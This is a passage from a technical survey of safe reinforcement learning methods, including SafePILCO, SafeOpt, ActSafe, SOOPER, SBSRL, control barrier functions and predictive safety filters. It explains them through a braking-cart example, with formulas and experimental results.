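5. If Q is above 1 − δ, run the policy on the system and add the new data to the model. If Q is also above a second, higher threshold, reduce ξ. Then return to step 3.

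The procedure ends when the learner has learned the task or runs out of trials. Polymenakos and colleagues found it best to start with a fairly high ξ, which makes the first policies cautious enough to pass the check. Running these policies improves the model, and ξ can then fall as the learner looks for better performance.

The adjustment of ξ resembles a Lagrangian update, but it responds to predicted risk instead of observed cost. If a policy would crash in half of its runs and the model predicts this risk, ξ increases without any damage to the system. A Lagrangian method has to run the policy to detect the risk.

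Q is 1 minus the probability of failure, so maximising R + ξQ is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of ξ for a failed episode. The objective therefore has the same limitation as other fixed penalties. In the three-action example, with a tolerance of just over 5 per cent, the check would block the bold action, but raising ξ would then make the learner choose the cautious action, never the moderate one.

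The initial policy in step 1 runs unchecked because no model exists yet. A team with a real cart would therefore have to start with a policy it already trusts to be safe, such as full braking from 1.5 m.

### Tests on three simulated systems

Polymenakos and colleagues tested SafePen on three tasks, each with a simulator in place of the real system, and left tests on real machines to future work. The learner received only the states and actions from the simulator, not its equations.

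In the first task, two cars approached a junction. The learner controlled the force on one car and had to cross without both cars being at the junction at once. Each episode lasted 25 seconds, divided into 50 steps, and the accepted risk was 10 per cent per episode. The 48 training runs used six starting arrangements, and each run had up to 15 trials. The baseline was PILCO with a fixed penalty around unsafe states, an approach that had earlier helped a robotic arm build a tower of blocks without knocking it over.

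| Method | Collisions | Trials | Collision rate | Average task cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePen | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 614 | 720 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed weight of 20 | 81 | 720 | 11% | 9.96 |

SafePen stayed under the accepted rate of 10 per cent and performed the task better than the two larger fixed weights, but had slightly more collisions per trial than a fixed weight of 10. Its advantage is that the team did not have to know that 10 was a good choice. A weight of 1 would have caused a collision in most trials, and 20 was worse than 10, so choosing a larger penalty was not reliable.

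In one of the 48 runs, every policy that SafePen proposed over 20 rounds of optimisation failed the check, so none was tried. No collision occurred, but the learner also gathered no new data to improve its model. In another run, the check blocked the first five policies and then accepted later ones. Wendl and colleagues avoid such a standstill by letting a cautious policy take over when necessary, and they prove that their learner is safe throughout learning.

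A smaller comparison separated the effect of the check from that of adjusting the weight ξ. With ξ fixed at 5, there were 36 collisions in 240 trials. With the check added and ξ allowed only to rise, there were none in 138 trials, but the task cost almost doubled, from 7.54 to 14.45. The full method, which also lowers ξ, had one collision in 97 trials at nearly the same task cost. When ξ started at 10, the full method had two collisions in 138 trials and a task cost of 12.66. Keeping ξ fixed at 10 gave no collisions in 240 trials and a task cost of 13.31. The check clearly made a poor initial weight much safer, but the evidence that lowering ξ improves performance is weaker.

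Polymenakos and colleagues also tried other ways of including safety in the objective, while still using Q for the check. Over 32 training runs, replacing Q with its logarithm in the objective led to four collisions in 166 trials, compared with 12 in 327 for Q itself. But the logarithm left four runs unsolved and a sum of the per-step probabilities left six unsolved, whereas Q solved all 32. An objective can therefore lead to fewer collisions partly because it produces fewer policies that are good enough to run.

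The second task was to heat two simulated rooms that shared one air supply. The simulator's settings came from measurements in a University of Oxford building. One room started at 15°C and the other at the target of 20°C. The second room had to stay below 20.5°C, and heating the first too quickly would push the second over that limit. The learner received 72 hours of initial data, then ran five 12-hour episodes with an accepted risk of 5 per cent in each. The team repeated the experiment ten times.

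Unconstrained PILCO broke the temperature limit in an average of 4.5 of the 5 episodes. SafePen never broke it and had almost the same average temperature error (0.95 against 0.94), which makes this its best result. A hand-tuned fixed penalty also prevented violations but raised the error to 1.24. However, 50 episodes without a violation are statistically compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 6 per cent, so they cannot confirm that SafePen's risk was below the 5 per cent limit.

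The third task was the hardest. A simulated swimming robot with two joints and an eight-dimensional state had to move forward through a thick fluid without bending its joints too far. In many runs without the limit, the robot bent its first joint with full force and used it as a paddle, which gained speed early but left the robot stuck. Each method started with ten episodes under a random policy and then had ten more to learn. The team again repeated the experiment ten times.

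| Method | Episodes with a violation, out of 10 | Best return (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1 | 7.4 | 10.63 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 0.3 | 4.80 |
| SafePen | 1.0 | 7.63 |

SafePen violated the limit in about one episode in ten, which matches the accepted risk of 10 per cent. This is encouraging but imprecise evidence that the check works as intended. Only policies with a predicted risk below 10 per cent could run, so accurate predictions would give an average below one violation in ten episodes. The number of violations also varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 1.0. It excludes violations in the ten random episodes at the start, which ran without a check and could damage a real robot.

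### SafePILCO

Three years later, *SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020) turned the method into an open-source Python tool. The original PILCO software was in MATLAB, and its programmers had derived every gradient by hand, so any new type of policy or reward required new derivations. SafePILCO computes the gradients automatically and connects to OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of simulated tasks. It keeps the rule for blocking policies and also records how often it blocks one.

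The new tests covered similar systems, with ten repetitions of each. The junction and heating tasks, both with an accepted risk of 5 per cent, had no violations. The junction task ran for up to eight episodes, and the check blocked an average of 1.4. The heating task ran for up to four, and the check blocked none. The swimmer averaged 0.4 violations in up to 12 episodes, with an average of 1.1 blocked. Its accepted risk was 20 per cent, twice the earlier level, so a direct comparison with the earlier swimmer result would be misleading.

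SafePILCO keeps PILCO's main attraction, that it needs little data. The version without safety constraints learned to swim from 625 data points, while 200,000 points counted as a small amount in a benchmark of other model-based methods. SafePILCO also has PILCO's restrictions. The designers must supply the reward as a formula that the model can evaluate, and the predicted state at each step must be roughly normally distributed. In a pendulum task, the team had to narrow the range of starting positions because a single normal distribution could not describe all the ways the pendulum might move.

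Even a perfectly calculated Q has a limitation, because it averages over all the possibilities in the model. Suppose that, given the data, there is an 8 per cent chance that the cart's brake is too weak for a new policy. Q is then 0.92, and the policy passes at a tolerance of 10 per cent. If the brake is too weak, the cart hits the wall on the first run. A method that plans for the worst plausible brake would have rejected the policy.

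## Planning against every model the data allow

A learner that plans for the worst plausible brake needs a rule for deciding which values are plausible, and a Gaussian process (GP) can supply one. The learner treats a dynamics model as plausible if, at every input, the model's prediction is within a certain number of standard deviations of the GP's mean prediction. It then runs a policy only if the policy would meet the safety constraint in every plausible model.

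### The confidence set and the number β

After n episodes, the GP gives a mean μ_n(z) and a standard deviation σ_n(z) for the next value of each state variable, where z is a state and an action together. The confidence set F_n contains every dynamics model f for which:

|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β_n · σ_n(z), for every input z and every state variable

The learner may run a policy π only if its expected cost stays within the budget d in the worst of these models:

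max J_c(π, f) ≤ d, taken over all f in F_n

The multiplier β_n has to be large enough for the set to contain the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues adapt a formula that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017:

β_n = B + √( 2 · (Γ_n + 1 + ln(D/δ)) )

D is the number of state variables. Γ_n is the *maximum information gain*, the most that n episodes of data could reduce uncertainty about the dynamics. With this β, the true dynamics lie in F_n after every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

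B is the RKHS norm bound. It limits the error e of the designers' initial model, both in size and in how abruptly it changes from one input to another. The kernel k sets the scale for both limits:

|e(z)| ≤ B · √k(z, z)

|e(z) − e(z′)| ≤ B · √( k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′) )

For the cart, the prior for full braking has a mean of 4 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting B to 2 means that the true value lies within 1 m/s² of 4, which is the designers' range of 3 to 5. If gentle and full braking have a correlation of 0.8, the errors for the two can differ by at most 0.63 m/s². An initial model that overestimates gentle braking by 0.9 must therefore overestimate full braking by at least 0.27. The designers have to supply B, since the learner does not estimate it from its data, and for a real machine they often do not know it.

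The next table shows how the plausible range narrows when B is 2, δ is 5 per cent, the noise in each stop is 0.5 m/s² and the stops average 4 m/s². The cart needs extra room for the noise in single runs, which the last column leaves out.

| Full stops recorded | σ | β | Plausible braking (m/s²) | Latest safe braking point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3 to 5 | 0.67 m |
| 24 | 0.10 | 5.3 | 3.47 to 4.53 | 0.58 m |
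| 99 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 3.72 to 4.28 | 0.54 m |

A conventional 95 per cent interval extends about two standard deviations on each side, but here β exceeds 5 because the bound has to hold at every input and after every episode, for any dynamics that B allows. The learner may therefore gain no information useful for safety from the first few stops. After the four stops that averaged 3.4 m/s² in the earlier example, the formula gives a range of 2.38 to 4.66 m/s². The prior already excluded values below 3 m/s², so the latest safe braking point stays at 0.67 m.

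### Growing a safe set from one safe point

In 2015, Sui and colleagues showed how a learner can enlarge a set of safe choices one trial at a time. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, uses a GP to predict the outcome of a whole trial from a few settings, such as where the cart starts to brake. It does not model the dynamics. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig write the safety condition for settings a as g(a) ≥ 0 in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). For the cart, g could be the gap left when it stops. The learner starts from a set S_0 of settings known to be safe and repeats three steps.

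1. It computes a confidence interval for g at every setting and certifies the settings whose interval lies entirely at or above zero.
2. Among these, it picks out the settings that might perform best and the *expanders*, whose measurement could lead to the certification of new settings.
3. It tries the most uncertain of these settings on the machine and updates the GP.

Suppose the cart brakes at 4 m/s², but the learner does not know this and can measure each gap only to within 5 cm. The designers know that braking a metre closer to the wall shrinks the gap by at most 1.5 m. Braking from 1 m leaves a gap of 0.50 m, so the learner can be sure of 0.45 m and can certify braking points up to 0.45/1.5 = 0.30 m closer. Braking from 0.70 m leaves 0.20 m, so it can certify another 10 cm, and from 0.60 m the next step is only 3 cm. The steps keep shrinking, and because of the 5 cm measurement uncertainty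 the certified set never extends past 0.55 m, although the cart would stop in time from any point more than 0.50 m from the wall.

The original SafeOpt defined safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp and colleagues object that safety and performance can conflict in robotics. A controller that reacts very strongly may follow its path closely on average, yet overshoot and demand more from the motors than they can deliver. Their version models each safety constraint separately from performance. They used it to tune linear and nonlinear controllers on a real four-rotor drone, and report that tuning was fast and respected the constraints. They also made flying speed an input to the GP, so that the learner could use data from one speed when choosing settings for another.

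Brogat-Motte and colleagues apply the same idea to systems with random disturbances. Their learner estimates the probability that a control keeps the system safe and the probability that the trial ends where operators can reset it. It tries a new control only if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough. However, the safety limit applies to each moment separately, not to the whole trial.

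SafeOpt works when there are only a few parameters to tune. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that explicitly maintaining a safe set restricts methods like SafeOpt to simple controllers, which rules out neural network policies with thousands of parameters.

### Safe policies that stay out of reach

A learner that expands from an initial safe set may never find the best safe policy. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable safe set as the result of repeating the expansion step forever from the initial safe point. This set depends on where the learner starts, as *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out.

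Suppose the cart can steer and a post stands in its way. The first safe policy passes well to the left of the post, but passing on the right is also safe and is quicker. If the learner gradually shifts its path to the right, its margin from the post shrinks towards zero, and so does the distance over which it can certify new paths. The paths on the other side have no certified neighbours, and the learner would have to hit the post to reach them in small steps.

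More trials do not help, because the obstacle is the gap between the two groups of safe policies. The guarantees therefore cover only the safely reachable set. *GoSafe* (2021), for example, proves convergence to the best choice in that set, which may not contain the best choice overall. If the designers know a safe policy that passes on the right, they can solve the problem by supplying it as well.

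### From settings to dynamics

SafeOpt uses only one set of results from each trial, not the data from individual steps. A learner can instead fit a dynamics model to the data from every step and use it to predict the outcomes of policies very different from those it has tried.

In 2017, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues extended safe expansion to unknown dynamics using *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every step as a system settles, as the energy of a pendulum does under friction. If it falls throughout a suitable region in every plausible model, the system cannot leave that region, so the learner can collect data there and then look for a larger region. Wendl and colleagues note that the method is hard to use in practice because it divides the state space into a grid and needs a manual reset at every time step. With 100 grid points per variable, the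 cart's two state variables require 10,000 points, but a machine with five variables would require 10 billion.

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, learns from whole episodes and needs no grid. It adds a policy π to the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies:

worst-case cost of π′ + allowance(π, π′) ≤ d

The allowance covers the extra cost that π might cause by acting differently from π′. A small change in an action can move the machine to a different state and affect all later costs, so the allowance grows with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode has 25 steps, each costing at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the next state changes by at most one unit per unit of action. If the two policies differ by only 0.001 at every step, this part of the allowance is 25 × 25 × 0.001/0.1 = 6.25, a quarter of the highest possible cost.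 Under this theory, each new policy can therefore differ only very slightly from the previous one.

ActSafe works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and runs the safe policy whose path it can predict with the least certainty. The data from these runs enlarge the set of policies it can certify as safe, and it then maximises reward within that set. A safe learner needs the first stage because it can try only policies it has already certified, and as Wendl and colleagues explain, these probably do not include the best one. Ordinary explorers can skip this stage by treating untried behaviour as promising. The certified policies with the highest predicted reward may also provide little of the data needed to enlarge the set. If the cart earns extra reward for smooth stops, for example, it may never brake hard enough to measure its full braking strength.

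For GP dynamics, As and colleagues prove that ActSafe is safe throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. They believe this was the first proof of both properties for a model-based learner with continuous states and actions. In simulation, a neural network version learned from camera images with far fewer safety violations than the methods it was compared with. Wendl and colleagues object that performance in the first stage can be arbitrarily bad, and that the policy trained in that stage is unrelated to the task.

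### A backup policy and a running total

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, lets the learner try a new policy without first certifying the whole policy, as long as a cautious backup policy could still take over in time. The backup policy may come from a simulator or earlier data, and must keep the expected cost within the budget in every model that the designers initially consider plausible.

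SOOPER first works out how much the backup policy could cost from any state s, in the worst plausible model:

V(s) = max E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ], taken over all f in F_n, with the backup policy in control from s

Searching through all plausible models is computationally infeasible. SOOPER instead simulates the backup policy in the mean model and adds λ·‖σ_n‖ to the cost of each step, where ‖σ_n‖ combines the standard deviations of all the state variables. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is never below the worst-case cost if λ is large enough:

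λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √D) · β/σ

C is the larger of the highest cost per step and the bound on the kernel, and σ is the noise. If C = 1, γ = 0.99, β = 5, σ = 0.1 and there are four state variables, then λ = 14,850. A predicted standard deviation of 0.0001 at one step adds about 1.5 to the estimated cost. In a simulated test with several values of λ, higher values kept costs within the limit more reliably but reduced the reward.

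During a real episode, SOOPER checks each action before carrying it out:

cost so far + γ^t · Q(s_t, a_t) < d

Q is the pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action and then immediately handing control to the backup policy. If the total is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over until the episode ends.

Suppose the cart moves at 2 m/s with 20 control steps a second, so it covers 10 cm per step. The backup policy brakes fully, the weakest plausible brake gives 3 m/s², and the budget is 1, the cost of touching the bumper at 0.2 m/s. At 0.80 m from the wall, the learner proposes to coast for one more step. The test allows this because the cart would then be at 0.70 m and the weakest brake needs 0.67 m to stop it. At 0.70 m, the learner again proposes to coast. From 0.60 m, the weakest brake would let the cart hit the bumper at 0.63 m/s, at a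 cost of 10, so the backup policy takes over and brakes from 0.70 m. If the true deceleration is 4 m/s², the cart stops 20 cm short of the wall and the learner gains a measurement of the brake. Once the data have raised the lower end of the plausible range to 3.47 m/s², the same test lets the cart coast to 0.60 m, and it stops 10 cm from the wall.

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof relies on the test before each action, which requires the cost so far, plus the worst-case cost of handing over to the backup policy at the next step, to be below d. At that next step, either a new action passes the test or the backup policy takes over at a cost that the previous test already included.

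### Simulated episodes that end at the takeover

SOOPER trains the learner's policy in episodes simulated with the dynamics model. Each episode ends as soon as the backup policy would take over on the real machine. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup policy would collect from that state. This trains the learner to avoid takeovers whenever it can collect more reward by staying in control. The simulated problem has no separate safety constraint, so standard learning algorithms can solve it.

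Wendl and colleagues tested letting simulated episodes continue past the takeover point. In two simulated tasks, costs remained high because the learner got no signal during training that its policy would trigger the backup. When episodes ended at that point instead, takeovers became rarer as training went on.

The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This replaces ActSafe's first stage, since a single objective now covers both the task and the collection of data. The second theorem concerns *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with always running the best safe policy:

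R(N) ≤ constant · Γ^(7/2) · √N

Here Γ is again the maximum information gain, which grows with the amount of data. If it were constant, the average loss per episode would shrink as 1/√N, so four times as many episodes would halve it. For very smooth kernels such as the squared exponential, Γ grows slowly enough for the average loss to vanish. For rougher kernels, Γ grows as a power of N, and that power has to be below one seventh for the average loss to vanish.

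This theorem compares the learner with the best safe policy overall, even if no series of small safe changes leads there from the first policy. In the example with the post, SOOPER could set off towards the right-hand side and brake before the uncertainty became dangerous, without ever running a policy that hits the post. But the backup policy must be able to rescue the machine from the states that the best policy visits. Otherwise it would keep taking over even when the learner had a perfect model.

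### SOOPER on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car with 60 control steps a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Delays in the motors and in the cameras that tracked the car made the task harder. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then learned from real runs. The team repeated the training five times, each with a different random seed.

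By the end of training, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the backup policy, and the measured average cost stayed within the budget throughout. The team repeated the test with a backup policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes of data. SOOPER again improved on the backup policy and kept the measured cost within the budget.

In simulated tests, SOOPER met the constraint in all five tasks, and where other algorithms also met it, SOOPER earned at least about as much reward. In another test, a robot had to find a target half the size of the one in its original training. A hand-written backup policy that only braked kept the robot within its limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with SOOPER's trained backup policy. Wendl and colleagues conclude that a backup policy can guide exploration as well as prevent damage.

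The team also added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The theorem does not cover this kind of noise, but SOOPER still met the constraint in all tasks. This suggests that the method has some tolerance to a wrong noise model, at least when the backup policy is cautious enough.

### Checking a finite sample of models

Vignola and colleagues replace the search for the worst model with a check on a limited number of models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete dynamics models at random from the GP prior and requires every policy to be safe in all of them. As data arrive, it clips each sampled model to the current confidence intervals. If these intervals contain the true dynamics, clipping can only bring a sample closer to them. In each episode, the algorithm solves this problem:

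maximise J_r(π, μ_n)

subject to J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f_1 to f_M

and U_n(π) ≥ e_n

The first constraint uses a reduced budget because none of the samples is likely to match the true dynamics exactly. If at least one sample is within ζ of the true dynamics at every input, the expected costs in the two can differ by at most:

Δ = ζ · √D · T² · C_max / σ

T is the number of steps in an episode, C_max is the highest cost per step, and σ is the noise. A policy whose cost is at most d − Δ in the close sample therefore has a cost of at most d on the real machine. The learner does not need to identify the close sample, because it applies the limit to all of them.

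The second constraint makes the learner explore. U_n(π) is the total predicted standard deviation along the policy's path, and e_n is the minimum that each episode must reach. If the policy with the highest reward falls below this minimum, the learner has to choose a more informative one. When no safe policy reaches the minimum, the model is accurate for every certified policy, and exploration ends. The safety constraint alone cannot end exploration, because the initial safe policies continue to satisfy it as long as the confidence intervals are correct.

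Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. Unlike SOOPER's theorem, theirs compares this policy only with safe policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. In the example with the post, the comparison would exclude policies that pass on the right. The learner may still certify some unconnected policies if its model is good enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

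### How many samples the theorem requires

The safety theorem requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ. The sufficient number is:

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − e^(−D · (B²/2 + φ(ζ))) )

The *small-ball exponent* φ(ζ) describes how rarely a random function drawn from a zero-mean GP stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The probability is e^(−φ(ζ)), so an exponent of 1 means about a 37 per cent chance.

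With four state variables, B = 2, an exponent of 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample an e^(−3), or 5 per cent, chance of being close to the truth for any one state variable. The chance of being close for all four at once is e^(−12), or about 6 in a million. The learner therefore needs about 490,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of including one that is close for all four.

The number rises steeply with B and with the number of state variables. With B at 3 it is about 11 billion, and with eight state variables and B at 2 it is about 79 billion. Designers who are unsure of B and choose a large value therefore need much more computation.

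An exponent of 1 is also optimistic, because the exponent would normally be much higher. In an episode of 100 steps with four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, Δ equals 200,000·ζ. To give up no more than one unit of the budget, the designers need a ζ of at most 0.000005, and random functions very rarely stay that close to zero.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their GP experiments. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the formula guarantees only about a 0.02 per cent probability of a close sample among 30. The bound covers the worst case for a very broad class of dynamics. The team found in the experiments that far fewer samples were enough, but the theorem does not cover 30 samples. Most of the GP tests used a quicker sampling method outside the theory, which draws each step separately instead of following one sampled model through the episode.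 In a separate comparison on two tasks, the sampling method from the theory caused no violations either, also with 30 samples.

### Why the mean model is not enough

A simpler learner could check safety only in the mean model, the GP's best single prediction. Vignola and colleagues compared this approach with SBSRL on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole attached to a cart. Over five seeds, planning on the mean model violated the limit in both tasks, while SBSRL stayed within it in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. Planning on the mean model fails for the same reason as in the braking cart example, where the learner assumed a braking strength of 4 m/s², because a policy that maximises reward under one model leaves no safety margin if the real brake is weaker.

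The race-car test used a neural network version of SBSRL. Before learning online, it trained on 25,000 steps of real driving from a safe but mediocre policy. The network received 45 numbers as input, including recent measurements and commands to compensate for delays. The team ran 75 episodes with each of three seeds. SBSRL earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that used only the average of its networks' cost predictions had higher costs during training.

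The budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres, so the car may still have touched an obstacle. Three seeds are too few to establish a low failure rate. The comparison with the average prediction is still useful because both versions started from the same data and trained networks.

### What the theorems guarantee with GPs and with neural networks

Both safety theorems guarantee, with high probability, that the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget, though SOOPER's theorem uses discounted costs. A single run can still exceed the budget. Both guarantees also require the confidence set to contain the true dynamics. Whether it does depends on B and the noise model.

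GPs become impractical for large datasets. The standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Both race-car experiments therefore used an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn to predict the same dynamics. The spread of their predictions replaces the GP's standard deviation.

An ensemble has no equivalent of the formula for β. If the training data include no worn brakes, the networks may all predict strong braking, and their agreement can then be mistaken for certainty. Engineers can compare the spread with measured errors and rescale it, but the result is reliable only for conditions similar to those in the data. Vignola and colleagues state that the GP theorems do not apply to their neural network version, which they call a heuristic.

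They used five networks in all their ensemble experiments. In a simulated cart-pole task, five were enough to keep the cost within the limit throughout learning, and larger ensembles widened the safety margin but slightly reduced the reward. Wendl and colleagues report that the spread of their ensemble gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. These results support the use of ensembles on the systems tested, but neither team has proved that an ensemble's predictions include the true dynamics.

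### A cheaper confidence interval

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) keep a formal guarantee but reduce the computation by replacing the GP with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their learner moves over a grid of places whose safety it does not know in advance. It stores a few running totals for each place, and a new measurement changes only the totals of places within a fixed distance λ. The time per update therefore does not grow with the amount of data collected.

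Instead of an RKHS norm bound, the designers supply L, the most that safety can change per unit of distance. Averaging measurements from places within a distance λ introduces an error of up to L·λ, which more measurements do not reduce. A smaller λ reduces this error but leaves fewer measurements to average at each place. The learner enters a new place only if both the place and a route back are certified as safe.

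In a simulation with real Martian terrain data, a rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees. The new method took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore and caused no violations, while a GP-based method took 10.73 seconds and caused one. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations, which matters when each iteration is a trial on a real machine. It also requires a finite grid and known transitions between places, so a rover could use it to learn which slopes are too steep, but the cart could not use it to learn how strong its brake is.

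## Correcting unsafe actions as they are chosen

Once SOOPER's backup policy takes over, it stays in control until the episode ends. A *safety filter* instead corrects individual actions. At every step the learner proposes an action, and the filter either passes it to the machine or replaces it, ideally with the closest action from which the system can still avoid failure. The learner can use any algorithm, and its own policy need not be safe. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, recommend filters because data-driven controllers seldom have formal guarantees, and a filter can provide one by keeping the state inside a provably safe set.

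Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter. Let Ω be the viability kernel, here the states from which some policy can avoid failure whatever the noise does. Let A_safe(s) be the actions that are certain to leave the next state in Ω. A perfect filter φ satisfies:

φ(s, a) ∈ A_safe(s) for every proposed action a

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s)

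Every action that reaches the machine is therefore safe, and the filter never changes an action without need.

### The cart's braking margin

If a cart is moving at 2 m/s and its brake may be as weak as 3 m/s², the filter has to start braking at least 0.67 m before the wall. If it starts at 0.50 m, the stopping distance for the expected 4 m/s², a cart with the weaker brake hits the wall at 1 m/s even under full braking. The required distance depends on speed, and for a cart moving at 1 m/s it is 0.17 m with the weaker brake.

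Like SOOPER, the filter has to test the state that an action leads to. In the SOOPER example, with 20 control steps a second, the learner proposed to coast at 0.70 m, and the backup policy braked fully instead. A filter looks for the gentlest braking that keeps the cart recoverable. Let u be the brake command as a share of full braking. With b at 3, one step at u lowers the speed to 2 − 0.15u and leaves about 0.60 + 0.004u metres, so the cart remains recoverable if:

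(2 − 0.15u)² / 6 ≤ 0.60 + 0.004u

The smallest command that satisfies this is about 0.66, so the filter brakes at about two-thirds strength for a twentieth of a second and then checks again.

If b is really 4, the cart slows more than the calculation required, so the filter can accept gentler braking at the next step. By correcting one action at a time, the filter can let the cart creep almost up to the wall, whereas SOOPER's full braking stopped it 20 cm short. Uncertainty about the brake then makes the cart start braking earlier but doesn't make it stop farther from the wall.

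The formula v²/(2b) identifies the cart's recoverable states. Most machines have no such formula, and filters differ mainly in what they use instead.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h gives every state a number that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast this number may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(s)

The constant α is positive. Far inside the set h is large and may fall quickly, but at the edge h is zero and may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. Many machines have dynamics of the form ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)·u, in which the action u enters linearly. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step, where u_L is the learner's action:

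minimise ‖u − u_L‖²

subject to ∇h(s) · (f(s) + G(s)·u) ≥ −α · h(s)

The objective is quadratic and the constraint linear, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

With x as the distance to the wall, a suitable function for the cart is h = x − v²/6, the gap that would remain after a full stop with the weakest brake. The inequality then reduces to:

u ≥ 1 − α·h/v

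With α at 10 per second and the cart at 2 m/s, the filter starts to require braking when h is 0.20 m and the cart is 0.87 m from the wall. It requires half braking when h is 0.10 m and full braking when h is zero. Oh and colleagues describe this as smoothly slowing any approach to the boundary. With a larger α, the braking starts later and is more abrupt.

The designers have to supply h, the dynamics and the limits of the actuators, and an obvious choice of h can fail. If h is the distance x, its rate of change is −v whatever the brake does, so the inequality contains no brake command for the filter to adjust. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) adds that barrier functions are typically defined in continuous time and do not guarantee that the machine can carry out the action they require. A real controller acts at intervals, which limits α. Suppose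 the controller acts 20 times a second, α is 40 per second and h is 0.06 m. The inequality still allows the cart to coast at 2 m/s, but one step of coasting takes h to −0.04 m. At this step rate, α should be at most 20 per second.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set, so designers don't have to guess a function that describes it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance d, which stands for everything the model leaves out and may take any value in a set D(s). Let l(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, that is negative in failure states. The *safety function* V(s) is the lowest margin the system reaches from s when the controller acts to maximize it and the disturbance takes the values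 that minimize it. The system can stay safe if and only if it starts in a state where V(s) is zero or more, so these states form the safe set.

To find V, a computer starts at a final time T with V(s, T) = l(s) and works backwards through the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

0 = min{ l(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∂V/∂s · f(s, u, d) }

The left-hand term keeps V from exceeding the current margin. The right-hand term makes V at earlier states account for future danger. As T grows, V stops changing inside the safe set. For the cart, the worst disturbance limits braking to 3 m/s², and the solution is x − v²/6, the barrier function used above.

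Fisac and colleagues use a filter that lets the learner's action through while V(s) is above zero. When V(s) reaches zero, the filter instead applies the action that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. A smaller correction would be enough in theory, but they prefer the stronger action because it adds a safety margin in case the model is wrong.

The method needs a model, a bound on the model's error, and a grid over all states, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as with the Lyapunov method. Fisac and colleagues used two variables for a drone, height and vertical speed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a backup policy and builds the safe set from states that this policy can bring back to a smaller safe set within a time limit. For a simulated wheeled vehicle at 5 m/s with three seconds to return, this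 set contained 98.18 per cent of the points that a reachability calculation found safe on a 256 by 241 grid. The comparison covers only two dimensions at one speed, where the exact safe set can still feasibly be computed.

### An escape route at every step

A *predictive safety filter* never computes the whole safe set. It looks for one safe route from the current state and repeats the search at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced a version for nonlinear systems with learned models. With a_L as the learner's action and N as the number of steps planned ahead, it solves:

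minimise ‖a_L − a_0‖

subject to s_(i+1) = f(s_i, a_i), with every s_i and a_i within its limits

and s_N ∈ S_T

S_T is a *terminal set*, a region in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. For the cart, it could be the states in which the cart is standing still short of the wall. Only the first action has to resemble the learner's, and the rest of the plan serves to bring the system to safety. From 0.80 m, for example, the cart can coast for one step and then brake fully.

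Sometimes the search fails even though it succeeded one step earlier. The rest of the earlier plan still leads to the terminal set, so the filter searches again with a horizon one step shorter. If the model is right, a solution must exist for this shorter horizon. The filter can keep shortening the horizon at each step until the system reaches the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

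With an imperfect model, the machine drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits for later steps by a share ε_i:

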